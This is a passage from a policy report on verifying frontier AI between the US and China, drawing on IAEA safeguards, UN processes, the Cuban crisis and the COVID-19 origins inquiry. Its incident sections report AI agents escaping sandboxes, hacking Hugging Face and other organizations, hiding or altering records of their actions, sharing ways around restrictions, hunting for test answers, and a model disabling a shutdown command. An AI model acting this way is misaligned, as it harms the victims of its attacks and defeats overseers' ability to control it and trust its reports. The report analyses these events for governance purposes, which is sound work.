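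The resulting safeguards agreement took effect in September 1989. On 31 December 1998, China signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information. The IAEA records that the protocol took effect on 28 March 2002. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that China was the first nuclear power to bring such a protocol into force.

Countries without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under safeguards, but under China's agreement with the IAEA, China decides which civilian facilities to offer and the agency chooses among those. The IAEA's annual reports have usually listed only a few Chinese sites, although China has more than 50 power reactors. China's additional protocol mainly concerns nuclear trade and cooperation with other countries. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that, unlike the British, French and American protocols,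 it does not provide for complementary access, the visits that let inspectors look beyond declared material.

None of this gives inspectors access to the weapons program. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reported that researchers learned from satellite images that China had expanded a site at Pingtong, in Sichuan, where it makes the plutonium cores of warheads. The IAEA has no right to visit Pingtong. Beijing accepted nuclear inspection on terms that left out what it most wanted to hide, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this because it recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state.

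A treaty that copied this arrangement for AI would inspect every country except the United States and China, the two it most needed to cover. Developing countries would have reason to object, and China would then lose some of the support that makes the UN useful to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better model because it treats members alike, though it has never covered a technology in which its two strongest members were racing each other.

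### The Scientific Advisory Board's brief

The UN has published one document specifically about verifying frontier AI, a 2025 brief by its Scientific Advisory Board. The board's scientists wrote it in their own name, with a disclaimer separating their views from the UN's. Their four routes to verification, through audits, software records, hardware and whistleblowers, use much the same tools Baker and colleagues described.

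The board considers computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. It therefore describes a reporting system in which a developer would give notice before training a very capable model, and the owner of the computers would confirm the notice before training began.

If Moonshot AI wanted to rent 30,000 chips from Alibaba for a training run, it would notify either the Chinese government or an international body (the brief allows either), and Alibaba would not start the job until it had confirmed the notice. No foreigner would need to enter the data center. But a UN agency would know only what Beijing chose to pass on if the notice went to the Chinese government, and China's secrecy authorities would have to approve a notice sent directly to the agency.

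The system would also fail when Alibaba trained its Qwen models on its own chips, because Alibaba would be checking its own notice. Many of the largest developers in both countries own at least some of their computers, so an outside inspector would still have to find out whether they were reporting everything.

A UN-wide system would have one clear advantage over a bilateral one because a treaty with many members could require data centers in all of them to report. The brief warns that developers can avoid some checks by renting computers in another country, and Washington and Beijing could not by themselves oblige a Malaysian data center to report. Governments that host large data centers might welcome such a treaty if membership also gave them easier access to chips.

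The board is more doubtful about monitoring devices built into hardware. Its experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also recognizes that some governments may see verification as interference in their domestic affairs. It suggests a neutral data center as one remedy, similar to the jointly checked one that Harack and colleagues described.

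The brief is weaker evidence of an international consensus than readers might expect from a UN document. The experts it thanks include Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager, who wrote several of the leading studies of AI verification, so it does not independently confirm their work. None of the people it names appears to represent a Chinese institution. Chinese officials could use the brief to support their own proposal, but they could as easily dismiss it as a Western plan.

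### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly has since created two permanent processes on AI, and neither has any power to check a developer. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the UN selected the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel's preliminary report in July 2026 assessed the evidence in seven areas, including the economy and security. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

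The panel has no right to demand data or visit a laboratory. It could still help negotiators by giving Washington and Beijing a shared account of which abilities are dangerous. They would need that before they could agree on what to check.

The Global Dialogue is a political meeting open to every government. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that, in written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking suits Beijing, whose own requests also emphasize capacity building. It suggests that most governments would not press China hard at the UN to open its laboratories.

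The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities before a UN review that September. The first co-chairs found that governments still disagreed about the "institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Agreement on priorities in 2027 would be a good result for this process. An inspectorate would need a separate treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than ten years to negotiate.

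### The argument against the nuclear analogy

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for an AI body similar to the IAEA. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that the nuclear comparison is misleading. They do not speak for the government, but they give the most developed Chinese case against modeling an AI agency on the nuclear one.

Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and needs rare materials, while AI spreads through open-source software and gains its value from wide use. Su and Jia write that AI is closer to solar power in that respect. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is. With AI, they think regulators and developers share a "common ignorance", because nobody can predict what the risks will be or where they will appear. They conclude that a central authority suits nuclear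 technology better than AI, which already has many overlapping rules and institutions.

They also object to the politics of the comparison. Treating the United States and China like the Cold War superpowers overlooks their economic ties and other countries' influence, and could encourage an arms race. The comparison may also remind governments of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted latecomers, giving them a reason to develop AI quickly before any rules take hold.

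Their argument is strong against a global agency for AI in general. The IAEA can treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no amount of computing power indicates nearly as reliably when a model becomes dangerous. An agency that tried to follow every copy of an open-weight model would fail.

This argument is much weaker against checks on the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of advanced chips. Su and Jia themselves say that controls should target the components through which the technology spreads, not its final forms. Chips are an obvious candidate. Su and Jia doubt that export controls can contain AI, and cite DeepSeek as proof, but an agreement to count chips would only have to establish how many each side had.

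### Washington and the consensus problem

American opposition is a more immediate obstacle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the scientific panel. Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit in November is consistent with this policy.

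As with the protocol on biological weapons, American refusal lets Beijing support a UN inspectorate without giving anything up. An inspectorate without American participation would cover Chinese developers but not the leading American ones, so China would have no reason to join.

A body that Beijing liked might also be too weak to satisfy Washington. A consensus rule would let each government block inspections at home, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Majority voting would prevent this, but both governments would fear being outvoted. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which makes a challenge inspection very hard to stop, is stronger than anything Beijing has suggested for AI.

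### Who would enter the laboratory

UN auspices could change which countries the inspectors come from. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can refuse a particular inspector, so a Chinese host could receive a team of Brazilians, Indians and Swiss. Beijing could then tell its public that it had admitted an international organization and not the Americans. Such a team would also reduce the risk of an inspector reporting smuggled chips directly to the US government.

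Placing inspections under the United Nations would not change the inspectors' access to secrets. A Brazilian engineer who read a training log in Hangzhou would learn as much from it as an American would. UN auspices would not keep intelligence services out either, since the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq. Chinese officials also remember their own disputes with international missions, including the World Health Organization's in Wuhan.

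An AI verification agency would have more trouble finding staff than the OPCW, which can hire chemists from almost any country. Most people who have worked on frontier training runs have worked for a few companies in the United States, China and Britain. The agency could train others within months to count chips and check seals, but to judge whether a training log was false, it would probably need former employees of the companies' competitors.

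International inspectors have worked on a similar problem. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began designing a system for checking plutonium from dismantled warheads. IAEA inspectors were to measure each sealed container with equipment that showed only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents met agreed criteria, so the inspectors would learn nothing about the weapon's design. Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, but the project ended in 2002, before either government had placed any of the material under inspection.

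## A serious AI incident: whether a shock would change Beijing's position

Engineers had working prototypes of the plutonium checks, but neither Washington nor Moscow was worried enough to use them. Supporters of whole-lab inspection expect that a serious AI accident would frighten Washington and Beijing into accepting checks they refuse today. This idea had a small test in 2026, when American AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into other organizations' computers. Chinese officials, state media and scholars commented on the incidents for months, and Beijing then agreed to a communication channel for AI incidents that included no inspections.

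### From accident to agreement

The argument is that an incident would reveal a danger both governments share, and leaders would raise their estimates of the risk. They would then value secrecy less relative to safety and tolerate more scrutiny. Because nobody has time to write a treaty in a crisis, they would adopt one that experts had already prepared.

Any of these steps can fail. A government may blame the incident entirely on the other side's carelessness, or conclude that it needs stronger AI of its own. The step about secrecy is the most doubtful for China. In the invented example of reciprocal visits, a frightening incident could make the agreement valuable enough for Beijing to accept five visits a year, just as a durable American law could. But the incident might also make Chinese officials more afraid of what visitors could pass on to foreign hackers. If the loss from each visit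 rose from three points to four, the agreement would have to be worth at least 20 points a year to Beijing instead of 15.

### What the missile crisis produced

The usual model for such a shock is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. After two weeks of threats and a naval blockade, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, so both leaders had a practical reason to want a faster line of communication.

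In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both ideas predated the crisis. An American disarmament plan of April 1962 had called for rapid communication between heads of government, and Washington and London had presented a draft of the partial test ban seven weeks before the spy plane's flight. Moscow rejected that draft, but after the crisis negotiators finished a similar treaty in ten days. This is good evidence that a shock can speed up an agreement that has already been proposed.

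The crisis did much less to advance inspection. Khrushchev offered to let United Nations observers confirm that the missiles had left Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to admit them. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that the Americans could photograph them. The photographs could not show what was still on the island, where Soviet forces kept about 100 short-range nuclear weapons until December. American officials did not learn of those weapons until 1992.

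The hotline required no verification, and each side monitored the test ban by itself, using air samples and later satellites. Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow a few inspections to check for underground tests within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow did not accept resident inspectors until the INF Treaty, a quarter of a century later.

The missile crisis also intensified competition. The Soviet Union had backed down partly because it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and it expanded its force from a few dozen to more than a thousand by the end of the decade. The crisis frightened Washington and Moscow, but it did not persuade Beijing to accept limits while China was behind. China, which did not yet have nuclear weapons, denounced the test ban as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and it exploded its first bomb in October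 1964.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 of its agents could exploit software flaws, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, which summarizes the later investigations. When some tasks proved impossible, agents found ways out of their sandboxes (isolated test environments), left notes for one another and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. None of the agents alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed an interest in altering the records of their actions. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) explains that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

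Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. OpenAI's first account named two models. A fuller account of how the agents had worked together came only on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their reports.

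Other disclosures followed. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered a similar admission by Anthropic that its models had hacked companies after escaping from internal tests. On 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models in its controlled tests, none of which caused known harm. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June. They had posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing answers to test tasks and ways around their restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

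### Chinese reactions

The party press initially blamed the American approach to AI. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it submitted, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), in the Global Times, quoted the analyst Chen Jing as saying that the case exposed structural flaws in closed American development. State-led accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face seeking Chinese help.

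The Chinese model's part in the defense was probably smaller than these accounts suggested. Hugging Face said that GLM-5.2 had helped it contain the attack quickly. But ChinaTalk reported that the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both investigations closely, found no evidence that open models had helped significantly with the defense during the attack. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that the two capitals had spent the week arguing over whose models others should use, although what a model had done was more important news.

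Some official coverage was more sober. *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the science ministry, reported on the investigations in neutral language and asked how to stop groups of agents from amplifying a risk together. The Ministry of State Security, which runs Chinese intelligence, retold the attack for the general public and warned that readers' phones and computers might be the next targets, according to a translation by Sinocism. In a 17 September article on the German wiki, the ministry argued that the gap between agents' abilities and the safeguards meant to contain them was widening.

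The most senior statement came from the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, in the CAC's journal in mid-September. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he listed six AI risks and put the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Antena 3's *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, relaying a Financial Times report, noted that the ministry had not asked Chinese companies to slow down.

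Chen Yixin's article suggests that leaders' estimates of the risk rose in 2026, as the argument implies. But most of the danger he described comes from foreigners using AI against the Party, and a government with that fear is more likely to see a foreign inspector as a threat than as a safeguard. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that Henry Gao, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, read the article as a red line before the September talks. He thought Beijing would not trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement.

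Scholars put more emphasis on the shared danger. In *Foreign Policy* on 31 August, Xiao cited the July attack as a reason for the two governments to keep talking. She worried mainly that an erroneous warning or an unplanned cyber action by an AI system could look deliberate, and that a government might have little time or information to tell the difference before it retaliated. She proposed that the relevant agencies in each country name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a more formal crisis channel, but she did not propose inspections. Dong, writing after the British test results, called for independent checks, but no Chinese official is known to have taken up her idea.

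China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, had a good opportunity to say whether Beijing would accept verification at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. He asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei, not Fu, asked for systems that would let states verify one another's compliance. Kratsios, for the United States, repeated his government's objection to "new global governance structures", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported. Beijing therefore did not have to state its position on verification.

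The incident channel announced the next day is the main diplomatic result, but the July attack was not its only cause. Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue in May, and Xiao had called that month for a way to communicate about incidents. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities and was too dangerous to release. As in 1963, the idea predated the crisis. Beijing also updated its domestic guidance on 14 September with an AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

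### How the place and cause of an incident would matter

The incidents of 2026 mostly involved American companies and American victims, the easiest kind of incident for Beijing to handle. After an accident in the United States, Chinese officials can criticize American companies with little risk to themselves and ask for information, and they may not need to give anything in return. OpenAI and the independent investigators published Chinese translations of their reports on the July attack, so Beijing learned a great deal about a failure inside an American laboratory without having to open a Chinese laboratory to outsiders. If Beijing demanded inspectors at OpenAI, Washington could ask for inspectors at DeepSeek. It was more useful for Chinese officials to warn their American counterparts against any ban on Chinese open-source models, which they did in talks, and GLM-5.2's role in the July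 attack helped them make the case.

After an accident in China, the developer would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and local officials might too. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In October outside researchers reported that a fleet of agents linked to Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said that it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. Some Chinese testers can evidently report unwelcome results, since the Chinese safety company Fangcun itself published its finding that DeepSeek's latest lightweight model sometimes disabled a shutdown command to keep working.

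The central government would probably respond to a serious accident at home by tightening domestic control, since it needs no foreign help to make a Chinese laboratory open its records. China's conduct over the pandemic's origins gives little reason to expect it to accept foreign inspection as well. The Soviet response to the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 is more hopeful. Moscow said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation, but Mikhail Gorbachev later described the disaster as a turning point, and in September 1986 Soviet negotiators agreed to on-site inspection of military exercises in Europe. Gorbachev already wanted to cut military spending, so Chernobyl was at most one cause of the agreement. Still, leaders may learn from an accident at home that secrecy has kept them ignorant too, and they are unlikely to learn this from a foreign one.

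If an accident crossed the border, the affected country would have evidence and could demand an explanation. China was the source of such an accident in November 2005, when an explosion at a state-owned chemical plant in Jilin poured about 100 tons of toxic chemicals into the Songhua River, which flows toward Russia. Local officials first denied any pollution, and Beijing told Moscow only after about nine days. China then apologized and let Russian specialists help sample the shared river, but gave them no right to inspect Chinese factories.

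An AI equivalent of the river samples would be records of what the agents did on the victim's computers, checked against the developer's logs. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether the attack was deliberate, but OpenAI needed weeks to establish what had happened. Washington could not have used an incident channel to warn about an escape that the developer had not noticed. Sharing logs could help show that nobody ordered the attack, and tamper-evident records of the kind Dong describes would make the logs more believable. Beijing would have good reason to demand such records from the Americans, and Washington could ask a Chinese company for the same in the next incident. Of the four cases, a cross-border accident seems the most likely to lead to a narrow, reciprocal check.

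A dispute over who caused an incident would make that kind of cooperation much harder. On 6 August the American startup Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox during a test, and Wired and Reuters reported the story the same day. Two days later Frontier Security acknowledged that it had left GitHub on the list of sites the model could visit. AI Under Heaven points out that Kimi K3 only read test answers there and did not attack anything. The correction came quickly because no government was involved and the mistake was easy to find.

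Beijing tends to deny first when governments are involved. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The commerce ministry called the charge baseless and threatened countermeasures, but repeated its willingness to talk, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Beijing has also refused to use existing lines of communication at tense moments. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

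Open-weight models complicate the question further, because a criminal in a third country could run a Chinese model on American chips. Beijing could truthfully deny launching the attack, even though the model was Chinese, as Washington could point out. An independent examination would help most in such a case, but each government would suspect the examiner of looking for evidence against it. Before any incident, the two governments would need to agree on an examiner and on which records to preserve.

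### Little pressure from the public

Public fear helped produce the 1963 test ban, since parents in America and Europe worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk. China has no comparable public movement on AI. In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. But *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang 2026) argues that the lack of opposition reflects state control as well as enthusiasm. Censors have deleted articles critical of AI policy and suspended the social media account of the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan after she warned about surveillance. The authorities have also dismantled most of the independent groups that could turn private worries into a campaign.

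A shock would therefore affect Chinese policy mainly through officials. Nobody outside the state could force Beijing to accept inspectors, or mobilize voters against them as a US senator might. If Xi decided an agreement served the Party's security, he would face objections from the armed forces and the security services but no ratification fight. Beijing could then act faster than Washington after a crisis, provided the information reached Xi.

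The state does respond to some public concerns. Wang notes that it moves quickly against products such as chatbots designed to create emotional dependency. Kyle Chan has compared AI safety to climate policy a decade ago, arguing that China will take meaningful action only once it sees the issue as a domestic priority. Air pollution shows what that might look like. Under public pressure over smog, Beijing's city government began publishing fine-particle readings in 2012. The same year, a vice minister demanded that foreign embassies stop publishing theirs. Public alarm led to more monitoring, but the government wanted to control that monitoring.

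Private worry about AI can also speed up the race to build it. In September a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu went viral. He expected AI to match his programming skill within six months to a year, but wrote that refusing to work would only let other companies get there. Irene Zhang (2026) quotes him in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* as saying that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. He also left one thought unfinished for fear of the censors.

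### Agreement or competition

The Mythos announcement in April had both effects within weeks. It helped bring Washington and Beijing back to negotiations, as MacCarthy and Schonander argue. But the program Anthropic set up to help others defend themselves grew to about 150 organizations in 15 countries and included no Chinese institution. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to the model, while Chinese officials came to treat Mythos as a threat.

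The July attack had a similar effect. Governments and laboratories talked more about incidents, but on 14 September Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Two months later he told CBS News that he did not mind guardrails but would not accept falling far behind. His administration tightened chip controls the same month. In Beijing, Chen Yixin wanted AI to strengthen China's military position against countries like the United States. A researcher at an institute under the industry ministry told *Science and Technology Daily* that defenders must use AI to fight AI. China Daily, though, called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

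A shock therefore seems to speed up both agreement and competition. After the missile crisis, Washington and Moscow quickly settled what they had already discussed and could carry out without opening their territory, and they kept competing in everything else. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. China signed it, but it gave no one the right to inspect a reactor. The incident channel of 2026 fits this pattern.

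Supporters of the crisis argument can fairly reply that the 2026 incidents were mild. They caused no known deaths and no known damage to Chinese infrastructure. A worse incident might change more minds, but it would not necessarily make an agreement more likely. In the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders had taken risks, both could see how close they had come to war, and few people had died. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid and killed patients in hospitals, Xi would be under pressure to retaliate. A near miss for which both countries shared the blame would probably help an agreement most, but nobody can plan for one.

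The two governments can decide in advance what measures will be ready when a shock comes. The Straits Times reported that even the scope of the incident channel was still unclear after Shenzhen. If a serious incident happened before the Miami summit, diplomats would have no agreed text on declarations, chip counts or preserving logs. They would probably return to the incident channel and add detail to it. A joint test of monitoring tools beforehand, like the one in 1988, would give them something more to adopt.

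## The COVID-19 origins investigation: what it shows about inquiry after a crisis

COVID-19 was a severe test of the idea that a shock could open Chinese laboratories to outsiders. The disease killed millions of people, and because the first known cases were in Wuhan, many governments wanted to know whether the virus had come from an animal or escaped from a laboratory there. Beijing let an international team into the city in early 2021, refused a second round of studies six months later and has since withheld much of what investigators asked for. No AI incident has come close to causing that much harm. But the investigation concerned a past event in one country, while checks on frontier AI would cover future development and could apply to two countries.

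### Australia's call and the Assembly's resolution

On 19 April 2020 the Australian foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international review of how the pandemic began and how governments had handled it. A few days later Prime Minister Scott Morrison suggested giving the World Health Organization (WHO) powers like those of weapons inspectors, so that its experts could enter a country without an invitation. China's ambassador in Canberra, Cheng Jingye, warned in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine.

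On 12 May 2020 China suspended beef imports from four Australian abattoirs, and on 18 May it announced tariffs of 80.5 percent on Australian barley. Restrictions on wine, coal and other goods followed. Chinese officials gave commercial reasons, and they had opened the barley case in 2018, before the pandemic. But in November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the call for an inquiry, along with older complaints such as Australia's ban on Huawei's 5G equipment. The call for an inquiry was therefore probably one of several causes of the trade measures.

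In the same week as the barley tariffs, China backed a resolution on the pandemic at the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. Xi Jinping told the Assembly on 18 May that he supported a WHO-led review of the global response once the pandemic was under control. The Assembly's list of the draft's sponsors included Australia and China. Payne and Hunt, in *World Health Assembly resolution on COVID-19*, welcomed the result as a commitment to an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" with a clear mandate to find the source of the virus.

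The World Health Assembly's *COVID-19 response* (2020) made two separate requests. It called for an "independent" evaluation of the international response that WHO had coordinated. On the virus's origin, members asked WHO's director-general to keep working with countries to identify the "zoonotic source", meaning the animal it came from, through "scientific and collaborative field missions". Beijing could vote for the resolution without accepting an independent inquiry in China, and the wording assumed that the virus had an animal source.

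### Terms that China helped to write

The terms of reference that WHO and China settled in July 2020 gave Beijing a say over who would investigate, since both had to agree on the final team (WHO 2020). They divided the work into short studies in Wuhan, followed by longer ones. Chinese scientists would carry out many of the first studies before any foreigners arrived, and the visitors would build on that work and avoid repeating it. The planned studies covered hospital records, early patients, stored blood and the animals on sale at the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first patients had worked or shopped. They did not include an audit of any laboratory, although one item suggested testing stored blood from groups that included laboratory workers.

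When American officials saw the terms, they complained that WHO had not negotiated them transparently and that the terms did not match the Assembly's mandate (Nebehay, 2020, *U.S. denounces terms for WHO-led inquiry into coronavirus origins*). The first complaint was fair, since other governments learned the details only after China had agreed to them. The second was weaker, because the Assembly had asked for collaboration with countries and had not mentioned laboratories.

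WHO sent China a list of ten foreign experts on 30 September 2020, and Beijing said two weeks later that it had no objection. The experts then waited three months to travel. In early January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he was very disappointed that Chinese officials had still not finalized the team's permissions, and the team arrived on 14 January.

### What the visitors could see

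The joint report published in March 2021 (WHO 2021) describes a team of 17 Chinese and 17 international members who worked together for 28 days. The international members spent the first 14 days in quarantine and met their Chinese colleagues by video. Chinese health rules kept them under monitoring for the other 14, so the two sides agreed on every visit and interview in advance. They visited two hospitals, two markets, disease control centers, a community center, an exhibition about the epidemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

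Chinese clinicians at 233 health institutions went through 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 and identified 92 patients who might have had COVID-19. After further tests and review, the investigators concluded that none had the disease. But the foreign experts could only examine the method and ask for more analysis, and the joint report gives the results as the Chinese researchers presented them. An AI inspector who received only a developer's own summary of its logs would be in a similar position.

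The main dispute concerned 174 patients who had fallen ill in December 2019. The team's work plan called for a review of raw interview data from early cases. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said after the trip that the team had asked for the original data on these patients and received mostly a summary. Chinese officials replied that the visitors had seen the records but could not copy them, to protect patients' privacy. The team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, also cited privacy among what he called "many good reasons" for the difficulty, according to myRepublica. Viewing without copying is a normal form of managed access, but here the two sides disagreed about how much the visitors had viewed, and nobody had kept an agreed record.

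On 3 February the team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to notes in the annexes to the report (WHO, 2021), staff gave the team a tour of the highest-security laboratory and a long presentation on bat viruses. They said that all staff had tested negative for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus, and that a database of samples was offline because of more than 3,000 cyberattacks. When the visitors asked whether anyone had audited the laboratory in response to the accusations, the hosts said that outside auditors came every year and had found no problems. The notes do not mention the team examining an audit report. The institute's director also asked the visitors to support its application to become a WHO reference laboratory, which suggests that she saw the visit partly as a chance to gain recognition.

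Some evidence no longer existed. Staff at one hospital told the team that national rules required them to dispose of samples after testing, and staff at another said they destroyed theirs after a week. These were ordinary rules, and the missing samples are not evidence of a cover-up.

The joint team rated an animal source, probably through an intermediate species, as the most likely explanation and a laboratory accident as "extremely unlikely". All members had equal status and decided everything jointly, so the Chinese half could in effect veto a conclusion. That August, Ben Embarek told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had wanted to leave out the laboratory theory and had agreed to mention it only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. The rating is therefore poor evidence of what the foreign experts would have written on their own.

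Tedros did not accept the report as final. On the day it was published, he said that the team had struggled with "accessing raw data", as Axios' *WHO chief* (2021) reported, and that he was ready to send more experts to look into the laboratory theory. More than a dozen governments complained in a joint statement that the experts had lacked "complete, original data and samples", according to BusinessLIVE's *Theory of Covid-19 lab leak must be looked at* (2021).

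### The refusal of July 2021

On 16 July Tedros (2021) set out five priorities for the second phase. Four concerned animals, markets, early cases and the places where the virus had first circulated. The fifth was "audits of relevant laboratories and research institutions" in the area of the first cases. He also asked China to share all relevant data.

Six days later Zeng Yixin, the deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan. He complained that one of its priorities was to investigate whether a laboratory in China had broken the rules and leaked the virus, according to Wang and Zhang (2021), in *China rejects 'compromised' WHO plan for study of virus origin*. Zeng said WHO's experts had already visited every place and met every person they asked to, China Daily reported. He proposed building on the joint study and extending the search to many more countries, Global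 Times reported. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that the Wuhan institute had never made or leaked the virus and that none of its staff had caught it.

Zeng's position had some basis in the agreed terms. Under those terms, the results of the first phase would shape the second, which might take place elsewhere in China, in neighboring countries or around the world. Since the joint report had rated a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, Chinese officials could argue that WHO was departing from the agreement. But the terms also required that no hypothesis be excluded, and if Chinese members had helped keep laboratory studies out of the first report, using that report to oppose an audit was circular.

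Politics had also changed between the two phases. In May 2021 President Joe Biden gave American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the origin of the virus, with a laboratory accident as one of two possibilities. A WHO audit that summer would have produced records those agencies wanted. In August the Chinese ambassador in Geneva asked WHO to investigate Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory in Maryland, and a coronavirus laboratory at the University of North Carolina. There was no good evidence linking either to the outbreak. The request looks mainly like retaliation, though it also shows that Chinese diplomats did not want China to be the only country inspected.

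### The advisory group and the white paper

WHO then moved the question to a permanent expert group, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). According to WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), the group would study this outbreak and help the world prepare for future ones. Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Says it May Be 'Last Chance' to Find COVID Origins* reported that SAGO's proposed members included Yang Yungui, a Chinese scientist from the joint study. SAGO could request information but had no right to enter a laboratory.

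In its first report, in June 2022, SAGO found that key data were missing and called for further study of the laboratory theory. Yang and the members from Russia and Brazil disagreed with that call. The most important new data came out by accident in March 2023, when foreign researchers noticed that Chinese scientists had uploaded genetic sequences from the Huanan market to an international database. The sequences showed that some samples containing the virus also contained traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The data soon became inaccessible. Tedros said China could have shared the data three years earlier.

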